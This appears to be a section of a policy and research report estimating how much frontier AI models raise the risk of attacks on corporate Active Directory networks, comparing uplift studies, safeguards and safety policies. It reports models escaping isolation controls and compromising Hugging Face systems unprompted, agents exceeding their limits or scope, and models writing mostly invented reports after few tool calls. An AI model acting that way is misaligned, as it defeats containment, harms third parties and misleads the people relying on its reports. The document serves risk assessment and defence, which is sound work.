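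The lag in open-weight models protects some networks more than others. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, has taken control of the Active Directory domain in Booz Allen's test, at least occasionally. For a network that weak, refusals by a better model may only inconvenience an attacker who is willing to switch to an open-weight one. Zero Energy was much harder, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed there even without its safeguards. An open-weight model several months behind would probably fail too, so restrictions on the Astra models still keep a scarce ability away from most attackers.

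Many attackers still use commercial assistants with safeguards, including the people behind the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned. The attacker who broke into hundreds of firewalls used at least two commercial services. These attackers may have chosen them out of habit and convenience, or the safeguards may not have hindered them. Either way, better safeguards could still stop some of them. But the copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled mostly ran on Chinese models, which suggests that other attackers readily switch when a cheap and permissive model is available.

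Safeguards on closed models might also slow down open ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers, and Anthropic's filters had kept the most advanced attacks out of those answers. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of such copying. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and any delay was short. Three months later, Moonshot had a model that scored 90.5 percent on a test where Kimi K3 had scored 33 percent.

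AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The lag of four to seven months is long enough to install security updates, but many Active Directory weaknesses take longer to fix. SpecterOps describes directories more than ten years old that contain hundreds of thousands of decisions, most of them undocumented and many made by people who have since left. SpecterOps sells software for this problem, but its description fits the official warnings about complex permissions. A company that has to work out who has access to what before it can safely change anything may need longer than the lag.

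## How much operators gain in speed and in usable detail

Studies differ in safeguards and in other conditions, and each of these can change how much an operator seems to gain. The table below compares the main tests of attacks. It also includes *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), a study of the related skill of reverse engineering, which means finding out what a program does without its source code. The table leaves out real intrusions, because nobody knows how the same attacks would have gone without AI.

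| Study | Who was tested | Use of the model | Baseline | Active Directory network? | Safeguards on? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 31 novices, 31 experts | Chat | Same people with a search engine | No | No | No significant uplift |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical participants | Chat | Separate groups without AI | Not described as one | Yes | Almost nobody finished the harder chains |
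| Sperisen and colleagues | No participants | Agent | Results of the earlier trial | Not described as one | Yes | Every challenge solved in under an hour |
| Hack The Box (NeuroGrid) | 120 AI teams, 958 human-only teams | Mostly supervised agents | Teams that chose to enter without AI | No | Varied | AI teams' solve rate 3.2 times as high |
| Lin and colleagues | Ten professionals, several agents | Agent | The professionals | No | For at least some agents | Best agent beat nine of the ten |
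| *Beyond Automation* | 40 security testers | Agent working with a person | Matched testers without a model | Not described as one | Model chosen for few refusals | 13 of 20 got into the internal network, against 3 of 20 |
| Happe and Cito (2026) | No participants | Agent | None | Yes | Unclear | All ten runs took over at least one domain |
| Booz Allen | No participants | Agent | Other models | Yes | Varied | Three of 30 models at the highest level |
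| AISI (Zero Energy) | No participants | Agent | An older model | Not described as one | No | Two models succeeded in every completed run |
| Basque and colleagues | 24 novices, 24 experts | Assistant inside an analysis program | Same people without it | No | Ordinary commercial models | Novices' rate of understanding nearly doubled |

The two studies that clearly used an Active Directory network had no human participants. None of the studies measured how much time a chat assistant saves a person attacking Active Directory, so any estimate has to rely on related tasks.

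### Skilled testers with an agent

*Beyond Automation* reports the clearest gain for skilled people. Each tester had eight hours to attack a simulated company network of Windows and Linux machines, with only one part reachable from outside. Half of the testers used Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese model.

All 40 testers gained a foothold in the outer part of the network, but the assisted testers were much more likely to get further. They averaged 15.3 valid findings, compared with 5.6 for the unassisted testers. The model cost about $7.50 per participant, or 5 percent of each participant's $150 fee.

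A tester without a model still earned the highest individual score. Two unassisted testers reached the internal network by a route that none of the assisted testers managed to use. Of the 13 successful assisted testers, 12 got in through the same web application. The agent may therefore raise average performance while steering people toward the same few routes. If attackers behave similarly, a defender who closes the usual route could stop many of them.

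Fifteen of the 20 assisted testers also strayed onto machines outside the permitted scope, compared with two of the unassisted testers. Criminals aren't bound by a scope, but unnecessary probes could alert a security team.

### Novices gained most at reverse engineering

Basque and colleagues gave each participant two programs to analyse and randomly chose which one they could use AI for. This avoids the main flaw in Meta's trial, where participants always did the task with the model second. They graded each person's written explanation and divided the score by the minutes taken. With AI, novices' score per minute rose by 98 percent, to about the experts' level. Experts' gain was small and not statistically significant.

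This measure includes people who only partly succeeded, but it can give a higher score to people who quit early. Somebody who earned one point in five minutes and then quit would score 0.2 points per minute, higher than the 0.17 averaged by the ten best AI users. Assisted novices and experts did not differ significantly, but that doesn't prove they were equally good. Still, the larger gain for novices matches the pattern in RAND's trial.

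Three participants reported a memory flaw that did not exist after the model suggested it, and they spent more than twice as long as average on the functions (named parts of a program) involved. Participants who more often asked the model to find flaws also tended to understand the programs less, but they may have asked more often because they were already struggling.

EURECOM, a French research institute that took part in the study, says in its summary that participants pursued false leads from AI in about 20 percent of sessions, but the paper doesn't support that figure. Twenty of the 96 written explanations contained a misunderstanding, and half of those came from people working without AI.

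### Speed among people who finished

RAND's 2.2-fold speed-up for novices covers only people who finished. AI may have helped slower people finish, which would lower the measured speed-up. In an extreme case, a helpful assistant could appear to slow people down.

Suppose 100 novices work without AI. Twenty finish in three hours, ten finish in six hours, and the rest fail. Of 100 similar novices with AI, 35 finish in three hours and 25 in six. AI has doubled the number who succeed, from 30 to 60, but the average time among finishers rises from 4 hours to 4.25, which makes it look as if AI slows people down.

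A better method is to count everyone who started and compare how many have finished at each point. Wan and colleagues published a chart of this kind for Meta's trial, showing the share of started phases that people completed within a given number of minutes. But someone who starts a phase ten minutes before the session ends has only ten minutes to complete it, so a suitable analysis would record an unfinished attempt as taking longer than ten minutes, rather than as a failure.

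IT Brief New Zealand misreported Hack The Box's NeuroGrid results, saying that AI teams completed up to 1.4 times more tasks in the same time. Hack The Box calculated the 1.4 figure from the median times of teams that solved each challenge, so it does not show how many challenges the teams solved.

### A faster stage in a long operation

Making one stage faster does not speed up the whole operation by the same amount. If *p* is the share of the original time that the stage takes, and *s* is the speed-up for that stage:

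*new total time ÷ old total time = (1 − p) + p ÷ s*

If one stage takes 40 percent of an operation's time and an assistant makes that stage 2.2 times as fast, the operation takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 2.2, or about 0.78, of its original time. That saves about 22 percent and makes the whole operation only 1.28 times as fast. Even if the assistant completed that stage instantly, the total time would fall by just 40 percent.

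Attackers often repeat the middle stages of an Active Directory attack, so an assistant that speeds up those stages could save much more time than one that helps only with entry. But none of the studies in the table shows how a person's time divides among the stages of a complete attack, so the value of *p* is unknown.

Time saved on one part of a task can also go into another. Basque and colleagues found that experts with AI worked up to 2.4 times as fast on functions that used standard algorithms. But they took more than three times as long on two custom functions, and their overall rate of understanding did not change significantly. EURECOM explains that experts often spent the time they had saved on the unfamiliar code. Bad advice about that code could also have slowed them down.

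The time an attack takes also differs from the time its operator spends on it. An agent that works for three hours but needs only ten minutes of attention may be no faster than a skilled person, yet one operator could supervise several such agents. AISI found that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved results on its simulated networks by up to 59 percent, without requiring particular technical skill from the operator. Someone using an agent can therefore make some progress by paying for more tokens, while a chat user has to put in more hours.

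### Indirect measures of specificity

Few researchers have directly measured specificity, meaning how well advice fits the target and works as given. A direct test would have specialists follow each piece of advice exactly and count how often it worked. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from invalid commands, false positives and participants' complaints.

More than a third of the agent's commands in the first Vienna experiment were invalid. This shows how often the model misused a program, but a valid command can still be useless if aimed at the wrong server. An invalid command may also need only a small correction.

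False positives are one measure of how accurate a model's claims about the target are. In *Beyond Automation*, experts rejected 25.5 percent of the 411 findings that assisted testers submitted. Unassisted testers submitted 139, and the published averages imply that experts rejected about 19 percent of them. The rejection rate was only a little higher with AI, but the number of rejected findings rose from about 27 to 105. Experts rejected some of these because they were too similar to other findings, not because they were false. A professional has to check every claim before reporting it to a client, whereas an attacker can try it and move on if it fails, provided the attempt does not set off an alert.

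One of Meta's experts thought the model was poor at identifying specific exploits. In the university competition that Tang and colleagues studied, contestants found the assistant's answers clear, but most rated its ability to give complete, correct and actionable solutions as moderate to low. The researchers caution that some contestants may have been unable to carry out good advice.

The reverse-engineering study came closer to a direct measure. Basque and colleagues checked whether the names that models and people gave to functions matched what the functions did. For the 13 functions that used standard, publicly documented algorithms, 85 percent of the models' names were correct, compared with 66 percent of people's. For the other 37, the figures were 57 percent for models and 65 percent for people, a difference that was not statistically significant.

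The models had an advantage where general knowledge was enough, but not where the answer depended on the particular program. Similarly, an assistant might handle Active Directory's standard features more easily than one company's complicated permissions. But the study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may be better at unfamiliar material.

### Why it helps to see the target's responses

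A model that cannot see the target can give more specific advice when the user reports more detail, even though its knowledge of Active Directory has not changed. If a user reports only that a login failed, the password may be wrong, the account may be locked, or the machine may not accept that kind of login, and the advice has to cover all three possibilities. The exact error message may rule out two of them, and the result of the next attempt narrows the possibilities further.

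An agent receives these responses automatically, while a chat user has to pass them on to the assistant. The first Vienna agent issued roughly 200 commands in an average two-hour run. A person who took three minutes to copy, run and report each one would need ten hours.

A survey in *Beyond Automation* fits this explanation. Ten of the 18 practitioners who mainly used models for small pieces of help said a common problem was that models misunderstood the target or the direction of the attack, compared with 17 of the 60 who mainly gave the model a goal and let it work. But 43 percent of the second group had problems with models exceeding their limits, compared with 6 percent of the first. The survey is weak evidence about the cause, because respondents chose how to use the models and could name only two problems each.

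In *Humans vs. Machines* (2026), Doria, De Rosa and colleagues tested the effect of information more directly by giving nine models the two programs from the earlier reverse-engineering study. Each model first had to use tools to retrieve parts of the program, and was then given the whole program as readable, reconstructed code. Having the whole program raised the open-weight models' average score by 2.7 points out of 7 on one program and by 1.4 on the other. Gemma 4, which is small enough to run on one graphics processor, improved from 3.2 to 6.8 on the first program and did about as well as the ten best people. The leading closed models did not improve significantly.

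Models did not always use the tools they had. In 12 of the 17 runs that scored zero, the model made at most two useful tool calls but still wrote a full, mostly invented report. Such a report may look specific to a beginner who cannot check it.

A small program like these does not change, so a chat user could paste it in. Much of a company network's condition can be learned only by running commands, so agents probably have a larger advantage there. A chat user who pastes in complete results could reduce that advantage, but would still be slower.

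### Models alone can outperform the people using them

A chat trial measures what people get out of a model, which may be much less than the model can do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of the gap. Its participants, who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Access to several chatbots raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper describes this as a 4.16-fold improvement, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high.

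Models working alone often did even better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49 percent and the assisted novices scored 25 percent. Most of these novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models, so they may have rejected some correct answers.

The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, on which novices with AI scored 28 percent and the best model alone scored 21 percent. This result is less reliable because a few participants had found questions from the exam online, although the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Another limitation is that only ten people did the multiple-choice and written tasks.

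RAND's two studies show a similar gap in hacking, where agents solved challenges that nearly everyone using a chatbot had failed to solve. Doria and colleagues found that the three best models working alone understood both programs about as well as the ten best people, and took about 11 minutes compared with 47 to 75 for the people. In both cases the agents used newer models than the people did, which explains part of the difference. Even so, poor results in a chat trial are weak evidence that the same model wouldn't help an attacker much if it were allowed to act by itself.

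The biology tests may exaggerate the gap for network attacks, because a written question gives the model most of the information it needs. In *Beyond Automation*, the agent working alone scored 76 points, against an average of 66 for assisted testers. But it spent its time on one web application and never reached the internal network, while some testers redirected agents that got stuck. The researchers report only one solo run, and even an agent with the assisted testers' 65 percent success rate would fail about a third of the time. The trial therefore suggests, but does not establish, that people helped agents get deeper into the network, which an attacker usually has to do to become domain administrator.

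## What the evidence implies for the risk that frontier models add

Most of the trials and tests measure how often a person or an agent succeeds. Marginal risk, the extra harm from a model, also depends on how many people attack, how often they try and how much damage each success does. A model could therefore add a lot of risk while barely changing the success rate, and one that does very well in tests could add little if attackers don't use it or if their main obstacle is something it doesn't help with.

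### Attackers, attempts, success and harm

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a December 2025 study led by the research organisation SaferAI, splits annual harm into four factors:

*expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success*

In the invented example below, AI modestly raises the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the chance that an attempt succeeds.

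| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 | 1.3 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | About 23 | 2.34 |

Successful attacks more than double, and so does total harm if each attack is as damaging as before. A trial that gave people the same task with and without AI would measure only the rise in the success rate from 5 to 6 percent. That rise alone would produce 12 successful attacks instead of 10, so the trial would miss about 11 of the 13 extra ones. It would probably not detect even that rise, because detecting it reliably takes about 8,000 people per group.

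The average success rate can also hide who benefits. If the 100 existing attackers improved from 5 to 7 percent and the 30 newcomers succeeded 3 percent of the time, the average would still be about 6 percent. A trial with beginners would then find that they nearly always fail, even though the newcomers would add two or three successful attacks a year.

The average harm per successful attack could rise or fall. If the extra attacks mostly hit small organisations and the average harm fell by 40 percent, total harm would rise by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2.34. If AI helped intruders find the most valuable data sooner, total harm would rise by a factor of more than 2.34.

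The case that frontier models add substantial risk to Active Directory networks depends on four claims:

1. Before these models, many attackers lacked the skill or the time to take over such networks.
2. A frontier model gives them help that they could not easily get elsewhere.
3. That help removes the obstacle that was stopping them.
4. Defenders do not gain enough from AI to cancel the effect.

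### Free tools and scarce skill

People could learn to attack Active Directory long before chat assistants existed. Free programs automate much of the work, and public walkthroughs teach it. Criminals have also had their own instructions, such as a leaked playbook from the ransomware group Conti that covered software to install and commands to run (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*). A model that only repeats such material adds little risk.

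The usual reply is that few people had the skill to use the free tools. A playbook is of limited use to someone who can't carry on when the network differs from the description. The low-skilled attacker who broke into hundreds of firewalls had well-known tools, stolen credentials and at least two AI services, but could not fix failed attacks or find another way in. That case supports the reply, but it also suggests that the assistants of early 2026 supplied only part of the missing skill.

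Free attack tools have long been public, so a chatbot's explanations probably add little risk. Agents may add more, because if attackers lack skill, an agent that can operate the existing tools supplies it, and its user doesn't have to buy or write anything.

### One new model or all of them together

How much a frontier model helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could use instead. On a network weak enough for an open-weight model to take over, a new frontier model may only save time. It adds more on a better-protected network such as AISI's Zero Energy.

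This comparison can understate the total increase in risk because the alternative keeps improving. If ten releases in a row each raise expected harm by 10 percent, the total grows to about 2.6 times its original level, even though every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warns that this could weaken standards across the industry.

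### Was skill the obstacle?

AI can be very good at a task without increasing attacks if that task was not the difficult part. Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as an example. Chatbots could write fluent emails by late 2022, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group's count fell suddenly in March 2023, which the group attributed to the closure of a free web domain service. Writing the emails was probably not what limited the number of attacks. But the figures do not measure how convincing individual emails were, and attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

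Rodriguez and colleagues looked for such obstacles more systematically. They used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident data, to choose seven common types of attack:

- phishing
- malware
- denial of service, which floods a target with traffic
- interception of communications
- SQL injection, which targets the database behind a website
- attacks on previously unknown flaws
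- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

The 12,000 cases show what attackers tried to do with AI, but not what had limited them. To identify bottlenecks, the researchers used incident data from Google's security company Mandiant and a survey of ten attack specialists at Google. The specialists estimated the resources a typical Google security expert would need to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI. The researchers counted a stage of an attack as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the total.

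| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing malware and other attack tools | 9 | 36% |
| Gathering information about the target | 7 | 19% |
| Reaching the final goal | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the compromised machines remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Installing malware | 2 | 3% |

Halving the cost of preparation would cut the total cost by about 18 percent, while making installation free would cut it by only 3 percent. Most of the 832 banned Claude users wanted help with preparation, so attackers seem to use AI where it could save them the most.

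The analysis is less informative about Active Directory. It has no separate stage for moving between machines or taking over a directory, so the effort for that work is spread among its seven stages. The 13 attacks also include Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which both needed elaborate custom software. A ransomware group that buys stolen credentials and uses free tools would put much less effort into preparation, and would probably spend a larger share of its time working inside the network.

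Some obstacles are not technical. In the SaferAI study, nine cybersecurity experts discussed ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Some argued that the hardest part of entering the business is getting an established group to accept you. One such group, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old ransomware code, but victims may be less willing to pay a group they have never heard of. If trust and money are the main barriers, AI will add fewer new attackers than its technical help suggests. It could still let existing groups attack more companies.

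### The experts' split over help inside a network

The same nine experts estimated how much AI would help at each stage of the ransomware attack. They generally agreed that a model that could solve only the easier benchmark tasks would hardly help an attacker get in, but that one that could solve the hardest would be able to exploit software flaws and might bring the chance of getting in close to 100 percent.

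They disagreed much more about what happens after entry. Estimates for moving between machines varied widely, and so did those for gaining privileges with the most capable models.

| Stage | Reasons to expect a lot of help | Reasons to expect little help |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining privileges | Most smaller companies have badly configured defences, and a faster attacker has less time to be noticed | Success depends mainly on how the victim set up the network, and automated defences can catch even a fast attacker |
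| Moving between machines | A model that solves the hardest puzzles can do hours of trial and error for the attacker | Skilled people are already good at this, and trial and error can set off alerts |

People may disagree partly because they have different attackers in mind. Suppose 60 percent of small companies have a weakness that would let an intruder gain full privileges. Even a perfect assistant could add only 10 percentage points for a skilled group that already finds the weakness in 50 percent of companies, but it could add 55 for a beginner who finds it in 5 percent. The study's questions were about fairly capable criminal groups, and some experts thought AI would mainly help the weaker ones.

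The estimates also date from 2025, and the experts had to base them on Cybench and BountyBench, neither of which contains a company network. Cybench is a set of puzzles, and BountyBench tests whether models can find, exploit and fix flaws in software. The 2026 tests, in which models took over whole practice domains, are more direct evidence, and they support the experts who expected models to help attackers a lot. But no security team was defending those domains, so the tests don't settle how often trial and error would get an intruder detected.

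### Do defenders gain as much?

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy proposal from October 2026, argues that AI can currently give defenders a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". It proposes giving defenders advanced AI before comparable attack capabilities become widely available. OpenAI supplies AI to defenders, so it has a commercial interest in this view. The view is still worth taking seriously because a company can give a model its complete list of accounts and permissions, while an intruder has to discover them piece by piece.

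The main objection is that fixing a weakness takes longer than finding one, because removing the wrong permission can stop a payroll system from working. The intruder needs only one route that nobody has closed. The SaferAI researchers left new defences out of their estimates because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. That assumption probably makes the estimated harm too high.

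In the invented example, 130 attackers with AI make 390 attempts a year. To bring successful attacks back down to ten, defenders would have to cut the chance that an attempt succeeds from 6 percent to about 2.6 percent.

Uneven progress in defence would not be enough. If half of all organisations cut an attempt's chance of success to 2 percent and the other half changed nothing, about 16 of 390 evenly spread attempts would succeed. If attackers could tell which organisations were weak and aimed all 390 attempts at them, about 23 would succeed, as if nobody had improved. The firewall attacker did roughly this, usually moving on from well-defended targets. AI could therefore make large companies safer while schools and small firms become more exposed.

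### Nine estimates of the total risk

The SaferAI study applied its formula to nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each, it estimated the harm without AI, with the AI of late 2025, and with a future model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. It combined the estimates by drawing many random values from each expert's range, which gives a distribution of possible harm instead of a single figure.

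The human experts covered only the ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

Estimated harm rose with the AI of late 2025 in seven of the nine cases. It fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Some of the model's explanations were that AI tools might mislead attackers or get in their way, but the researchers also found a statistical cause. For each quantity, such as the harm per attack, they calculated the average from the lowest, most likely and highest values:

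*average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6*

Suppose an attack most likely costs the victim $1 million but could cost anything from $0.5 million to $20 million. The average is about $4.1 million. If the model keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to between $0.5 million and $2 million, the average drops to about $1.1 million. The model often gave narrower ranges, so the two decreases are poor evidence that AI hinders attackers.

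The simulated experts also seem to have underestimated the risk. Where the researchers could compare them with human experts, the two groups gave similar probabilities, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the rise in total harm was sometimes more than ten times as large. The human experts were only nine volunteers and could be wrong too, but the comparison suggests that the other eight estimates may be too low.

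The study also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in harm. When every factor rises, the calculation is:

*share of the rise due to one factor = log(ratio for that factor) ÷ log(ratio for total harm)*

In the invented example, the extra attempts account for 48 percent of the rise, the extra attackers for 31 percent and the higher success rate for 21 percent. In the study, by contrast, no single factor dominated across the nine cases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. The simulated experts attributed this to the police attention that more attacks attract and the infrastructure they require. The campaign in which one small operation got into more than 600 firewalls in five weeks suggests that the experts may have underestimated the number of attempts, although it is only one case.

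Two of the nine attacks involve Active Directory. In both, state hackers take over an electricity company's directory and use it to reach the equipment that controls the power supply. For the larger company, the simulated experts reasoned that the AI of 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a model able to solve all the benchmark tasks probably could. The study therefore offers little evidence about how much AI help with the directory itself would add to the risk.

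The estimates are for attackers with full access to the model's abilities. If safeguards kept three quarters of the attackers in the invented example from getting any useful help, and stopped the same share of the newcomers from joining in, successful attacks would rise from 10 to about 13 instead of 23.

The formula also leaves out attacks that no criminal started. According to OpenAI's policy proposal, the company's models got past their isolation controls during internal tests and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. The risk of such incidents depends on how well developers contain their models, not on how many people misuse them.

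The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The approach is still useful because it forces people who disagree about AI risk to specify which factor they disagree about.

### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, both at Cisco, argue that many studies treat a model's success at hacking tasks as direct evidence of danger. A proper risk assessment also covers how often attackers would use the ability and how much harm would follow. They expect attackers to adopt AI if it cuts costs, allows many more attacks, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who the attackers are, whether AI makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it draws in new attackers.

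They tested this approach on chat assistants by writing 100 technical questions that both attackers and administrators might ask and putting them to three leading models of the time. The models answered at least 90 percent of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 were correct on a little over half, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a third.

Despite those scores, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate. Chat assistants helped people learn and work somewhat faster, but did not let complete beginners carry out whole attacks or allow a dramatic increase in scale. The later RAND trial supports that judgement, since almost nobody finished the harder challenges with a chat assistant.

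The test included questions about obtaining credentials and gaining privileges but none about moving between machines, a gap that matters for Active Directory. Lukošiūtė and Swanda explain that some kinds of question make little sense outside a particular attack. A test made up of standalone questions will therefore tend to miss the stages where an attacker most needs advice about a specific network.

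Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk from chat assistants as moderate, but warned that risk would increase considerably if somebody automated the work that follows a break-in and released the tool openly. Happe and Cito's free harness automates much of that work on a practice network. Agents also need less expertise from the user and can work on several targets at once. By Lukošiūtė and Swanda's criteria, the risk from the agents of 2026 is therefore higher than moderate, though how much higher depends on how many attackers adopt them.

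Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so broad testing may give warning before attackers notice them. They reply that researchers have limited time and have to set priorities. Both points are reasonable, but progress is now so fast that a defender who waits for proof of widespread misuse may have little time to prepare.

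### "Material uplift" in developers' safety policies

AI developers publish safety policies that describe which abilities would require stronger safeguards. The thresholds in these policies are often vague, like that of the company that set its cyber threshold at "material uplift" without giving a figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies, and none scored as high as 25 percent for defining how much risk the company would accept. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" without any condition that an outsider could measure.

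If a company's policy sets no numerical threshold, two people can accept the same evidence and disagree about whether a model has exceeded its limit. Novices in RAND's study gained 18 percentage points on the easiest challenge and almost nothing on the harder ones. A company could call that result material or immaterial, and nobody could show that it had broken its own policy.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, puts "material" help in its lowest tier. The tiers do not mention company networks or Active Directory, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

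| Tier | What the model can do | Possible Active Directory example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or "material technical assistance" with known methods | Advising an intruder about a well-known weakness |
| 2 | Gives small organisations "substantial capability uplift", e.g. by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets | Taking over a reasonably well-protected company network by itself |
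| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Taking over a well-defended network by a new method |

Under this reading, a chat assistant could help many people attack badly configured directories and still belong in the lowest tier. OpenAI's tiers for chemical and biological weapons are more precise than the cyber tiers in one respect, because they have a baseline date. They compare a novice's results with what the tools of 2021 would have allowed.

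The framework's definition of severe harm also fits Active Directory attacks poorly. It includes risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If AI led to 200 extra intrusions that cost $5 million each, the losses would total $1 billion, but each intrusion would fall far below the threshold.

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, is a separate document. Under it, the company does not release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the policy also requires safeguards during development. The word "sufficiently" leaves the company almost as much discretion as "material" does. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the policy.

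Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical, OpenAI's highest level. OpenAI describes this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Taking over a poorly maintained Active Directory network requires much less skill, so a model may endanger many ordinary companies well before it reaches that level.

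Anthropic substantially rewrote and restructured its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The original version matched levels of capability with required safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had also committed to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has main chapters on recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review.

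That was the fourth revision in less than five months. Frequent revisions make it harder to hold a company to its earlier commitments, but Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most new versions, so outsiders can at least see what it changed.

A usable definition of material uplift would specify the people, the task, the comparison and the size of the gain. For example, a company could set its threshold at a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of technically trained non-experts who can take over a specified Active Directory network within a week, compared with similar people who have only a search engine and existing attack tools. Researchers could test for that rise, but the company would still need data from real misuse to estimate how many more people would attack and how often.
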